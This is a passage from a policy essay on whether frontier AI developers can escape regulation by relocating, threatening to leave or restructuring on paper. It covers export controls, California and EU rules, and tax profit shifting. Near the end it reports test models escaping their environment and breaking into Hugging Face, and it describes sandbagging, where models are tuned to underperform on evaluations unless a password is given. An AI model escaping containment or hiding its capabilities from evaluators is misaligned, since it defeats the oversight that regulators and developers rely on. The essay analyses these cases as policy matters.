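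Larch might have a stronger case against the use of IEEPA. Congress barred the president from using that act to block "informational materials", in order to protect the free exchange of ideas. Legion had argued that Anthropic's models qualified. If a court agreed, the president could still freeze Larch's bank accounts but might need export controls to keep its weights in the country. Redwood treats IEEPA as a way to block both weights and money, and doesn't discuss this limit.

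A developer has a better chance in court when it can show that the government acted out of spite. On 27 August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided most of Anthropic's case over the February measures in the company's favour (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, denied the company a proper chance to respond beforehand, and exceeded its powers under the supply-chain statute. Just before calling Anthropic a threat to national security, Hegseth had considered declaring it essential to national security and forcing it to supply its models without restrictions, and the court did not see how it could be both.

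That ruling came exactly six months after the first measures. A developer trying to leave, with its accounts frozen and its chips stuck at a port, might not survive that long even with a winning case. The ruling would also do little to stop a president who decided, after deliberation and with a full written record, to keep frontier developers in the country, because courts give the government considerable deference on national security when it can explain its actions.

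### Offers from Europe

Anthropic's troubles in Washington prompted three European approaches in less than four months. In March Matthias Mieves, a Social Democratic member of the German parliament, proposed offering it a base in Berlin, Paris or Munich, with European investors and a promise that governments would work with it. Daniel Abbou, head of Germany's AI industry association, told Deutsche Welle that he liked the idea but doubted it would work (*AI: Could Germany adopt Anthropic?*, 2026). Amazon and Google were among Anthropic's main investors, and it relied on American cloud services and capital markets, so moving might endanger its contracts and funding.

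National Technology News' *UK targets Anthropic expansion after US defence dispute* describes British officials' proposals for a larger Anthropic office in London and a stock listing in both countries, neither of which would require the company to leave the United States.

During the June controls, Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, asking the EU to explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* notes that Pröll offered legal certainty, market access, capital and compatible values, but did not say how the move could happen. He admitted that people would doubt it was possible. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* called the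 plan unrealistic, partly because Trump would probably retaliate. Two weeks after the controls ended, an Anthropic representative told the European Parliament that the company would keep cooperating with the US government.

None of these governments offered looser rules, unlike the countries in the two-government game, and Anthropic would still have been subject to the EU's AI Act if it had moved to Vienna. Pröll offered protection from sudden orders, which is closer to the competition that Tiebout's admirers hope for.

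But this competition can't restrain Washington if Anthropic can't accept an offer to move. Export controls that would stop Larch from leaving to avoid a well-designed safety law would also stop Anthropic from leaving to avoid an order it considers arbitrary. Congress could write clearer limits on when the Commerce Department may use these controls. Until it does, a developer's protection against a bad order comes mainly from courts, customers and public criticism, which are forms of voice.

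### Leaving slowly, or leaving without the company

A developer could try to leave gradually, so that no single step causes alarm. It might expand in London, list its shares there, hire most new staff in Europe and run more of its models in foreign data centres. The law currently leaves some room for this. A January 2025 rule required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to any country, according to the legal news site JD Supra, but the Trump administration dropped it that May.

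Redwood expects even a slow departure to meet resistance, and points out that the company would still depend on American banks and cloud providers. The licence requirement in the June letter also covered transfers from one foreign country to another, so Larch could not assume that weights already in London were beyond Washington's control. Still, a gradual move makes it hard for the government to decide when to act, because acting early would punish ordinary business expansion, while waiting would give the company more abroad to fall back on.

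An allied government might try to protect a developer that moved there. Redwood doubts this would be enough, since the United States has pressured allies before, for example by using sanctions to make European companies comply with its Iran policy. The United States could also prosecute the developer's leaders and cut off its American cloud services without sanctioning the host country.

Staff are the hardest part of a developer to hold. If Larch's best researchers resign, fly to Paris and start a new company, they break no export rule simply by leaving. They can't take the weights, and Redwood doubts that what they remember would be enough to compete with American developers. Mistral, which former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded in Paris in 2023, shows that such a company can become a serious developer. It also shows how hard catching up is, since its models still trail the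 American frontier. (Its founders already worked in Paris, so they are not an example of people fleeing American rules.)

Controls meant to keep technology in the country could even lead people to leave. Rozenshtein warned that a lasting ban on foreign access to weights would shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the models, and make it much harder for American companies to recruit from abroad. A French engineer who can't work on Larch's main model in San Francisco has a good reason to work for another employer in Paris.

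China has gone further to stop people from leaving. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for about $2 billion. Although the company had already moved, the Chinese government reviewed the deal and barred its two cofounders from leaving China, according to Fortune (2026). In April 2026 the government blocked the sale. A lawyer quoted by Caixin Global (2026) thought the move to Singapore itself helped trigger export rules. The powers Redwood describes would not let an American president stop engineers from leaving the country in this way.

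### Moving to another American state

Larch could move its headquarters from San Francisco to Austin without an export licence. Its chips are already in Texas. It would keep its banks, investors and cloud contracts, and its foreign employees could keep working on its models. California has no export-control agency, and courts would almost certainly strike down a state law forbidding companies to move their computers out of state, under the dormant commerce clause. Tesla moved its headquarters from Palo Alto to Austin in 2021 and kept its large factory in California.

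Moving between states is therefore much cheaper than moving abroad, which helps explain why companies threaten to leave California. But leaving the state would gain Larch little, because none of the three state AI laws depends on where a developer has its headquarters. If Larch moved to Austin but kept its Californian customers, California's act might still apply to it.

A US state that based its rules on where a developer has its offices or trains its models could not stop developers from leaving. Congress could base a law on location because export controls could stop developers from moving abroad to avoid it. But the president controls how export controls are used, and a president who disliked the law could approve the licences and allow Larch to leave.

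## Threatening to leave as a bargaining tool

A company can benefit from the option to leave without using it. Larch might tell Texas legislators that it will train its models elsewhere if they pass a strict bill. If they drop the bill, Larch gets what it wanted and saves the $2 billion that moving would have cost. The threat works only if the legislators believe that Larch might really leave and fear losing it.

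### Which threats to believe

Suppose the bill applies to models trained in Texas. Legislators value the protection it would give at $1 billion a year, and the jobs and taxes that Larch brings at $3 billion. If they pass the bill and Larch stays, Texas gains 1. If Larch leaves, Texas loses 3 and gets no protection, because the law no longer applies to Larch. With p as the chance that Larch leaves, the bill is worth passing if

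(1 − p) × 1 > p × 3,

which means whenever p is below 25%. Legislators who are 70% sure that Larch is bluffing should still drop the bill.

The legislators can estimate p with the leaving test. Over five years, Larch breaks even on the move if it saves $0.4 billion a year. Larch knows what the law would cost it, but the legislators may know only that moving would save it between $0.2 billion and $0.5 billion a year. If every figure in that range is equally likely, there is a one in three chance that leaving would pay. That is above 25%, so the threat works, even though Larch would probably have stayed.

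Larch's threat should hardly change this estimate, because a company that means to stay can make the same threat just as easily and has just as much reason to. A signed lease on a data centre in Oklahoma would be better evidence, as would letting the state's auditors see what compliance would cost. A company that deals with many legislatures might also leave one jurisdiction even if it loses money by doing so, so that the other legislatures take its next threat seriously. If it threatens to leave and then stays, they learn to ignore its threats.

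If the bill is sales-based, a threat to relocate fails the leaving test no matter how expensive the law is. Larch can still threaten to stop selling in Texas, but that kind of threat is stronger against a small market than a large one, because Larch would lose less by withdrawing from a small one.

Companies often predict that start-ups or engineers will leave, rather than threatening to leave themselves. Nobody can call this a bluff, because the company has not promised to do anything.

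### Two days in May 2023

On 24 May 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at University College London that the company would try to comply, but "if we can't, we'll cease operating". *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) explains that Altman was worried about the draft's "high risk" category, which might have brought extra safety requirements for models such as GPT-4.

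Altman was talking about what OpenAI could do, not what it was willing to pay for, and mentioned "technical limits to what's possible". Legislators can check a claim like that more easily than a claim about costs, because they can ask which requirement is impossible and then ask other engineers whether they agree.

Thierry Breton, the EU's industry chief, and several members of the European Parliament criticised the remark. On 26 May Altman tweeted that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave. Mukherjee and Coulter report in *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI says has no plans to leave Europe* that Kim van Sparrentak, one of the members working on the act, told Reuters she hoped Parliament would keep standing firm.

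OpenAI's threat to leave the EU was weak from the start. The AI Act applies to AI sold in the EU, so OpenAI could have escaped it only by giving up one of the world's largest markets. *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes documents showing that OpenAI also lobbied to weaken the act while publicly calling for stronger rules. The final act set separate duties for general-purpose models instead of classing them all as high-risk, which is close to what OpenAI wanted. Lobbying seems more likely to have caused this than a threat that lasted two days, though other companies and some European governments also wanted lighter treatment for these models.

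### The fight over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to test them, limit any serious risks, keep the ability to shut them down and undergo an annual outside audit (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*).

On 21 August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to California State Senator Scott Wiener to oppose his AI safety bill, SB 1047. Kwon predicted that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state" (OpenAI, 2024). He also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. Kwon did not write that OpenAI itself would leave. He mainly asked that Congress, rather than the states, regulate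 frontier models.

Wiener replied that leaving would make no sense because the bill applied to any company doing business in California, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He also said that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill. Brice reports that he described talk of companies fleeing as a "tired argument".

The leaving test supports Wiener on the first of Lofgren's two warnings. The bill would still have covered a developer that incorporated in Nevada but kept its Californian customers. Refusing to release models in California would have worked, but the developer would have given up the market in the country's most populous state. The prediction about entrepreneurs has the same weakness as the first warning, since a founder who chose Austin over San Francisco would still have had to comply to sell to Californians. A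 founder might reasonably have feared what California would pass next, but Kwon did not make that argument in his letter.

Ordinary lobbying had already changed the bill. Wiener removed a proposed new regulatory body and the criminal penalty for lying to the government, and made other changes that industry wanted. Anthropic, which had criticised an earlier version, then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

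Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public false confidence when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large system, whether or not the setting was high-risk. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against curtailing innovation, but he did not mention companies leaving.

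These objections are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also singles out the largest models and imposes the same duties in every setting. SB 53 differed mainly in demanding much less, with no shutdown duty and no compulsory audit. Newsom may have vetoed the first bill and signed the second because he feared losing the industry. Or he may have wanted to please it, or to avoid defying the eight members of Congress who had asked for a veto, or Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed the first bill separately. He had also said he wanted rules with a better basis in evidence, and he may have thought a year of expert advice had supplied it. ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* reports that critics said the first bill would "kill California tech", but nothing public shows that this persuaded him.

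### OpenAI's promise to stay in California

The next dispute was about charity law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in 2025 wanted to restructure so that investors could own shares in its business. A $19 billion funding deal depended on this. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state and could have sued to stop the restructuring.

In early September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if regulators blocked the plan (The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*). OpenAI answered that it was proud to be a Californian company and had "no plans to leave" (Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025)). This answer did not contradict the report, because a company can discuss leaving without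 planning to.

Leaving California probably wouldn't have saved OpenAI's deal, though with $19 billion at stake, the company could have afforded an expensive move if it would have. Bonta's authority as California's attorney general extends to nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, and OpenAI's nonprofit was already a Delaware corporation. Delaware's attorney general was reviewing the plan too. But California would have lost the jobs and taxes, so the prospect of a move might have worried Bonta even if it wouldn't have helped OpenAI legally.

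Bonta and OpenAI reached an agreement on 27 October. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI promised to keep the headquarters of its nonprofit and its new for-profit company in California, and to preserve the power of the nonprofit's safety committee to halt a model's release. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, and the memorandum says he relied on these promises.

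The promise to stay is weaker than it sounds because it is subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law and to the nonprofit board's freedom to pursue its mission. Another clause requires OpenAI to give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before either headquarters leaves the state. It lets him hire experts at OpenAI's expense to review the plan, but does not expressly allow him to forbid it. Three weeks would be very little time for California to pass a new law in response.

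Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's pledge to stay in California helped clear path for potential 2027 IPO* summarises a later *Journal* report that Altman helped win approval by assuring Bonta that OpenAI would stay and expand. Altman wrote publicly that he had told Bonta OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued. Both accounts could be true, because once the newspapers had reported talk of leaving, the state had reason to value a promise to stay, and OpenAI could benefit from that promise without making a threat.

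It is not known whether Bonta would have objected without the promise. According to the settlement, OpenAI brings California thousands of jobs and over $1 billion a year, which is small in a state economy of about $4 trillion. Critics quoted in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* thought he had settled for too little, because the same people could sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company it was meant to control. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked him to reopen the deal, citing evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026).

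### Why the EU postponed some of its rules

In July 2025, 46 executives of European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. They argued that the act endangered European AI companies and made it harder for other industries to use AI, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). They were complaining about displacement, the loss of business to foreign rivals without anyone moving. US Vice President JD Vance had attacked the EU's "excessive" regulation that February.

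The Commission at first refused. On 4 July its spokesperson said that there would be "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. But in November it proposed delaying the act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. The final law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules were due to start. It delayed many of them by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

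The official explanation is mostly about lateness. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) notes that the technical standards companies needed to comply were behind schedule, as were the national bodies meant to check compliance, and that this had made the burden heavier than expected. Anyone can verify that the standards were late, and asking companies to meet unfinished requirements would have been hard to defend.

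But the late standards do not fully explain the delay, since the EU could have given its standards bodies more staff or issued temporary guidance instead. When the European Commission proposed the delay, it also warned of higher costs and slower innovation, so worry about competitiveness was part of its stated case. The documents do not show how much that worry mattered, because both explanations lead to the same delay.

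The delay did not touch the duties on general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out, even though frontier developers are the companies best placed to withhold important products from Europe. The Commission gained its powers to enforce those duties on schedule, on 2 August 2026. The executives had wanted a pause before the duties began in August 2025, according to Kroet (2025), in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*, but they didn't get one. The law that delayed the other rules also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. If the EU was afraid of losing business, it seems to have worried more about its own manufacturers, banks and employers than about OpenAI leaving.

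### The push to override state laws

Federal preemption means that a national law displaces state laws on the same subject. Kwon asked for something close to it in 2024, arguing that one federal policy would serve innovation better than a patchwork of state rules. Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter, but doubted that it would.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an order against such laws, citing the race with foreign adversaries and the difficulty of complying with fifty sets of rules.

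Officials said that state laws would make the country lose business, but nobody has shown that this happened. California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, so the December 2025 order could not have been based on business already lost because of that law.

Preemption also appeals most to companies that cannot escape state laws by moving. If Larch could avoid California's law by relocating to Austin, it would have less reason to lobby Congress. But the state frontier laws cover models offered to customers in the state, wherever the developer is based, and leaving the United States is harder still. Persuading Congress to override these laws may therefore be Larch's only way to avoid them without losing customers. Such lobbying is a use of voice, directed at a higher level of government. Preemption would not necessarily weaken the rules, since the recent Senate draft would override state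 laws but also let the federal government block unsafe models.

### Laws that passed despite the warnings

California and New York both advanced AI safety bills in 2025, which suggests that legislators did not generally believe AI companies would leave. OpenAI opposed California's SB 53, but Newsom signed it in September, the same month the *Journal* reported talk of OpenAI leaving. New York's RAISE Act passed both houses in June with support from most Republicans and nearly every Democrat, although some in the industry warned that it would drive companies away.

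Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, answered the warning that companies would leave in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. He pointed out that New York imposed cybersecurity rules on financial firms in 2017 and data-security rules on a wider range of businesses in 2019, and "Wall Street did not relocate to Delaware". As the bill's sponsor, he had reason to choose a flattering example, and banks might stay in New York for many reasons even if the rules were expensive. But the 2019 law covers any business that holds New Yorkers' personal data, wherever the business is located, so moving out of the state would not have exempted it. Moving would not exempt a developer from RAISE either if it wanted to keep its customers in New York.

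The warnings may still have influenced what the laws contain. Both states dropped compulsory outside audits, and a legislator who is unsure whether companies will leave can weaken a bill instead of abandoning it. Counting the laws passed would miss such an effect. But industry lobbying could have had the same effect without anyone believing a threat, and the public record isn't enough to tell the two apart.

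### Asking California for tougher rules

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's AI law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report this. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law on 21 August. The company wanted it to cover models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents.

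Newsom signed an order in September that gave a working group two months to suggest improvements to the state's AI safety laws. On 15 October, Anthropic proposed that independent evaluators report dangers to the attorney general, who could ask a court to stop a model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. Anthropic also proposed that outside auditors work inside the leading companies, and that a state-run fund pay them so that they would not depend on the companies they audited. In a letter on 20 October, OpenAI supported auditors and shutdown controls but not court orders to block models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*.

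These letters are voice in Hirschman's sense, from companies that know where the existing law fails. Companies were already using voice before 2026, sometimes alongside threats to exit. OpenAI was lobbying in Brussels when Altman talked about leaving Europe, and Anthropic was negotiating over SB 1047 in 2024. In 2026, however, OpenAI asked for more regulation of a kind it had earlier opposed. The break-in is the obvious reason, because a company that has just had to admit that its models attacked someone else's computers would get little sympathy for threatening to move to Texas.

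The companies can also gain from a law. Bores describes a company that cuts its six months of model testing because a rival tests for only three and launches first. If Larch already pays for careful testing and audits, a law that makes its rivals do the same costs it little and removes their head start. A company that helps to write a law can also limit it. OpenAI proposed to define serious incidents as those in which a model could get past an outside party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in but not, for example, a model that deceived its own developer during testing. Anthropic agreed that companies should be able to shut models down quickly, but argued that a law focused only on shutdowns would give false comfort.

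The requests may still be sincere. Anthropic's proposal would let a court stop Anthropic's own work, which would be a large concession if the company only wanted to burden its competitors. A good test will be whether both companies keep supporting these measures once a bill contains deadlines and fines.

If California does adopt them, the option to leave may matter more. A company gains little by moving to avoid SB 53, but a power to halt training or internal use would be different, because that work may happen before the company has sold anything in California. A California court could probably enforce such an order more easily against a company in San Francisco than against one in Austin that trains its models in Texas. Moving to Austin might then help Larch avoid the order, so its threat to leave would be more believable than OpenAI's were.

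## Moving on paper: tax havens and corporate structure

Moving to Austin would disrupt Larch, and the US government might block a move to Paris. But a company can sometimes change which rules apply to it by changing which company in its group owns which assets, and that takes little more than legal paperwork. Multinationals have long cut their taxes this way. Economists have estimated how much revenue governments lose, and governments have recently built a defence against the practice, so tax offers the best evidence on exits that happen only on paper.

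### How profit moves when nobody else does

Suppose Larch's French company takes in $1 billion a year from European customers and spends $600 million on staff and computing. France taxes the $400 million profit at 25%.

Larch then sets up a subsidiary on an island that taxes profit at 5%, and transfers the European rights to its technology to that subsidiary. The French company sells the same model as before, but now pays the island company a royalty of $350 million a year for the right to sell it.

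| $ million a year | French company | Island company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit before | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Tax before | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Profit after | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| Tax after | 12.5 | 17.5 | 30 |

Larch saves $70 million a year. Its engineers, computers and customers are all where they were, and the island company may amount to a filing cabinet and a part-time director. (These figures are invented, and leave out American tax for now.)

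Tax law addresses this with the arm's-length principle, which requires companies in the same group to charge each other what they would charge a stranger. That works well enough for copper, which has a market price. But nobody sells the European rights to a frontier model on an open market, so France would struggle to prove that $350 million is too much. According to Gidron, Wier and Zucman, in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, the principle often isn't well defined for intangible property, and tax agencies lack the capacity to enforce it.

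Multinationals can also shift profit by mispricing ordinary goods their subsidiaries sell each other, or by having a subsidiary in a high-tax country borrow from one in a haven. An AI developer's most valuable property may be its model weights, so intellectual property is the obvious route for shifting its profit.

### Measuring what the havens take

Companies don't disclose how much profit they shift, so *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) estimates it by comparing profits with wages. In most countries, foreign-owned firms report slightly less profit per dollar of wages than local firms do, but in tax havens they report far more. In Ireland in 2015, foreign firms reported about $8 of profit per dollar of wages, while local firms reported about 50 cents. If a foreign firm there pays $100 million in wages and reports $800 million of profit, the method treats $50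 million as earned in Ireland and $750 million as shifted.

Profits shifted to all havens added up to an estimated $616 billion in 2015, or 36% of the profits that companies booked outside their home countries. As a check, records of international payments gave a similar total, with $649 billion in unusually large royalties, interest payments and management fees flowing from high-tax countries to havens.

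Gidron and colleagues have since extended the estimates to 1975–2023. The share rose from 4% in 1975 to a peak just before 2018, then slipped to 34% by 2023. Profit shifting cost governments about 8% of their corporate tax revenue that year. An earlier update, summarised by UNU-WIDER (2022), had found that international efforts to curb profit shifting weren't working.

The later decline came entirely from American multinationals. In December 2017 Congress had cut the federal corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% and put a minimum tax on some foreign profits, so American companies had less to gain from havens. The timing suggests that this law contributed more to the decline than the international campaign that began in 2015, which was meant to affect companies from every country.

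The method assumes that without tax havens a foreign firm in Ireland would make no more profit per dollar of wages than an Irish one, but a foreign drug company, for example, might really be more profitable than an Irish builder. Tørsløv and colleagues checked whether differences in industry, equipment or research spending could explain the gap, and found that they could not. Critics argue that such estimates count some profits twice, and Gidron and colleagues reply that the national accounts behind their figures do not. The existence of a large gap is more certain than the exact percentage, because a gap of sixteen to one would still be large even if the estimate were well off.

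The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, also objected that the original study confused ordinary tax competition between developed countries with evasion through rogue ones, like equating rich New Yorkers who move to Florida with people who shelter income in the Cayman Islands. The study's list of havens does include Belgium, Switzerland and the Netherlands, where many multinationals do real work. But New Yorkers who move to Florida have to live there, whereas the method tries to count only profit that has arrived without the corresponding activity. France loses the same revenue from Larch whether the island is respectable or not.

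### A tax that another country can collect

In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals, after talks run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The tax applies to groups with revenue above €750 million a year, and many countries began charging it in 2024.

The calculation is done country by country, so Larch cannot hide its island profit behind the high tax it pays in France. The island company made $350 million and paid $17.5 million, which is 5%. At 15% it would have paid $52.5 million. The shortfall of $35 million is called the top-up. (The rules exempt some profit in proportion to a company's local payroll and physical assets, but the island company has neither.)

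Three rules determine who collects the top-up, in this order:

1. The island can collect it through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it doesn't, the country of the group's parent company can, under the income inclusion rule.
3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can, under the undertaxed profits rule.

An island that refuses to charge 15% therefore no longer saves the company any money, as long as some other country in the queue collects the tax. The $35 million goes to a foreign treasury instead, so the island has a reason to collect the money itself. The Fair Tax Foundation's *The global minimum tax is bruised but very much alive and kicking* (2026) lists Barbados, Guernsey, the Isle of Man and the United Arab Emirates among the havens that have introduced top-up taxes. According to RegFollower, the OECD's register listed 50 places with an approved domestic top-up tax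 by 2026.

This changes the two-government game, because a country that undercuts the floor now attracts no companies and loses revenue, even if it never wanted a floor.

Larch still has a reason to use the island after the top-up. It now pays $65 million in total, $35 million less than if all its profit stayed in France. The OECD (2026) therefore expects the tax to reduce profit shifting by between 22.6% and 44.6%, which would leave more than half of it in place.

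The first results of the global minimum tax are modest. It raised an estimated €79 billion to €109 billion in 2024, or 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax revenue, according to Reuters' *OECD says global minimum tax boosted revenue, not job losses*. The OECD compared companies just above the €750 million threshold with companies just below it. Those above paid tax at higher rates, but there was little evidence that they had cut jobs or investment.

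Michel (2026) notes in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* that the revenue was about a third of what the OECD had projected in 2023. Michel, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, also thinks one year is too soon to look for lost investment. That seems fair, since companies plan factories and data centres several years ahead.

### The exemption for American companies

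President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in early 2025, and Congress drafted retaliatory measures against countries that used the undertaxed profits rule. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) explains that the G7 governments agreed in June 2025 to exempt groups with an American parent from the second and third rules, on the grounds that American law already taxed those groups' profits enough. The 147 countries and territories in the wider talks accepted the exemption in January 2026.

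Larch benefits because its parent is a Delaware corporation. It still has to pay any domestic top-up tax the island charges, but if the island charges none, France can no longer collect the missing $35 million.

The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, at an effective rate of roughly 12.6% to 14%, but it lets companies average their taxes across countries. On the French and island profits alone, Larch pays an average of 7.5%, so it would owe some US tax. If it also makes $500 million in other countries that tax it at 25%, its average foreign rate rises to about 17%, above the US minimum. It would then owe little or no additional US tax, and its island profit could still be taxed at 5%.

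The exemption therefore gives havens a reason to drop their top-up taxes, because American groups would keep the saving. But Sarson (2026), in *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump's exemption*, notes that the OECD's rules recognise a domestic top-up tax only if it treats all groups alike, so a haven can't offer a lower rate to American groups alone. It could still abandon the tax altogether if most of its business were American. Sarson, who heads tax policy at the accounting firm KPMG, had not seen this happen.

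Estimates of how much the exemption weakens the minimum tax vary. Britain's tax authority expects it to reduce annual revenue from the tax by £600 million, or more than a quarter, to £1.6 billion, according to the Morning Star's *Britain losing £600m a year from US exemption to landmark international corporation* (2026). Michel argues that the exemption hardly weakened the tax, because in 2024 the new rules had raised American companies' tax rates less than other companies'. But temporary protections shielded American groups that year, so the 2024 figures may understate what the full rules would have collected from them. Even with the exemption, the OECD expects the tax to raise $91 billion to $155 billion a year worldwide, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026).

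Michel also thinks governments could have achieved much the same by each taxing its own multinationals, as the United States does. But a company can undermine that plan by changing its nationality on paper. Mondaq's *The Pillar Two Side by Side Safe Harbour* already raises the question of whether groups from other countries should add an American parent company to qualify for the exemption. A French group that did so would benefit from a location-based exemption without moving its staff.

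### Getting around the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies according to where a company sells, so Larch's island company would do little to help Larch escape it. A company that wants to avoid the act and keep its European customers has to look for gaps in the act's definitions. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) mapped these gaps by reading the act as a hostile lawyer might. They use the word "avoision" for conduct that complies with the letter of a law but defeats its purpose and saves the company money.

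The taxonomy has three tiers: a company may try to escape the act's scope entirely, qualify for an exemption, or get into a category with lighter duties.

A company could try to avoid the EU's AI Act by having staff outside the EU review its model's output and send only their own decision to Europe. Suppose a recruitment firm runs an AI system outside the EU that ranks applicants for jobs in Paris. Staff in the same office read the ranking and send the French employer their own shortlist. The act covers systems whose output is used in the EU, but the firm could argue that the employer received only a human decision. The staff's involvement would hardly make applicants safer, because people tend to rely too much on advice from AI. The act's drafters partly foresaw this and used the preamble to extend the act to output that a company *intends* for use in the EU, but a court would still have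 to decide whether the shortlist counted as the system's output.

The second tier includes the act's exemption for AI that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. The exemption doesn't clearly exclude commercial research, so Larch could label a project as research, keep the findings secret and later use them in its products. Yew and colleagues compare this to Japan's whaling fleet, which killed about 330 whales a year under a scientific exemption. Larch would still have to comply once it sold a product in Europe, so the exemption would mainly free the earlier work from supervision. The act also partly exempts open-source models, but not those it classes as posing systemic risk, so this exemption offers less to a frontier developer.

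The third tier includes disputes over who counts as the "provider", the role with the heaviest duties. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. Suppose Larch sells a system for summarising documents, and a French bank uses it to decide who gets a loan. The bank has changed the system's intended purpose to a high-risk one, so the bank takes over the provider's duties. Larch therefore has a reason to describe the purpose as narrowly as it can, even if it knows that banks will use the system for loan decisions.

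In other cases, the bank might itself try to avoid a provider's duties. A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system also becomes its provider, so the customer may steer the system with written instructions instead of retraining it, then argue that it has modified nothing. Microsoft similarly argued under European data-protection law that a school, rather than Microsoft, was responsible for telling students about their data.

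### Staying just under the line

The EU's systemic-risk category covers most models trained with more than its threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Larch could train a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, keep it for internal use and distil it into a smaller one with 5 × 10²⁴, which may perform nearly as well. If Larch sells only the smaller model in Europe, and regulators don't count the large model's training towards its total, Larch stays under the threshold.

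Larch could also spread training across many separate machines, some of them outside its control. The total would then be hard to measure, and Larch would have a plausible excuse for not knowing that it had exceeded the threshold.

The minimum tax also has a threshold, set at €750 million in revenue. *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (2024) finds that more than €300 billion of multinationals' profits fall outside the tax, and that havens can go on offering low rates to companies below the threshold. Those companies usually have less profit to tax, whereas an AI model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations may be as dangerous as one trained with more.

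The EU's AI Office can respond by classing a smaller model as a systemic risk because of what it can do. That requires measuring capability, and a developer could manipulate this measure too. It could publish only the tests on which its model looks unimpressive, or train the model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Yew and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 and Claude models so that a password in the prompt controlled how well the models scored on a test. Volkswagen similarly built cars that polluted less during tests. Inspectors who can examine the model itself are more likely to catch such manipulation than inspectors who only read the developer's results.

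Yew and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that there was little documented avoision of the AI Act, so their examples are mostly predictions based on other laws. Courts may reject some of these tactics. They cite estimates that compliance costs up to €400,000 for some systems and models. A start-up might use the tactics to save that much, but the sum would be trivial for a frontier developer. Larch would be more likely to use them to avoid a delay or an unwelcome inspection.

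### Why a model is harder to shift than a profit

Paper companies are as cheap for an AI developer as for anyone else. Suppose a law applied only to developers registered in France, and Larch could avoid it by spending $5 million on a new parent company. Under the leaving test, the switch would be worthwhile if it saved Larch just over $1 million a year for five years. The break-even point for physically moving was $0.4 billion. Legislators who tie duties to a registered office can therefore expect to lose the companies that find those duties at all expensive.

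Laws can treat a group of companies as one company. The minimum tax and California's AI law both count the whole group's revenue. A government can write such a rule without an international agreement.

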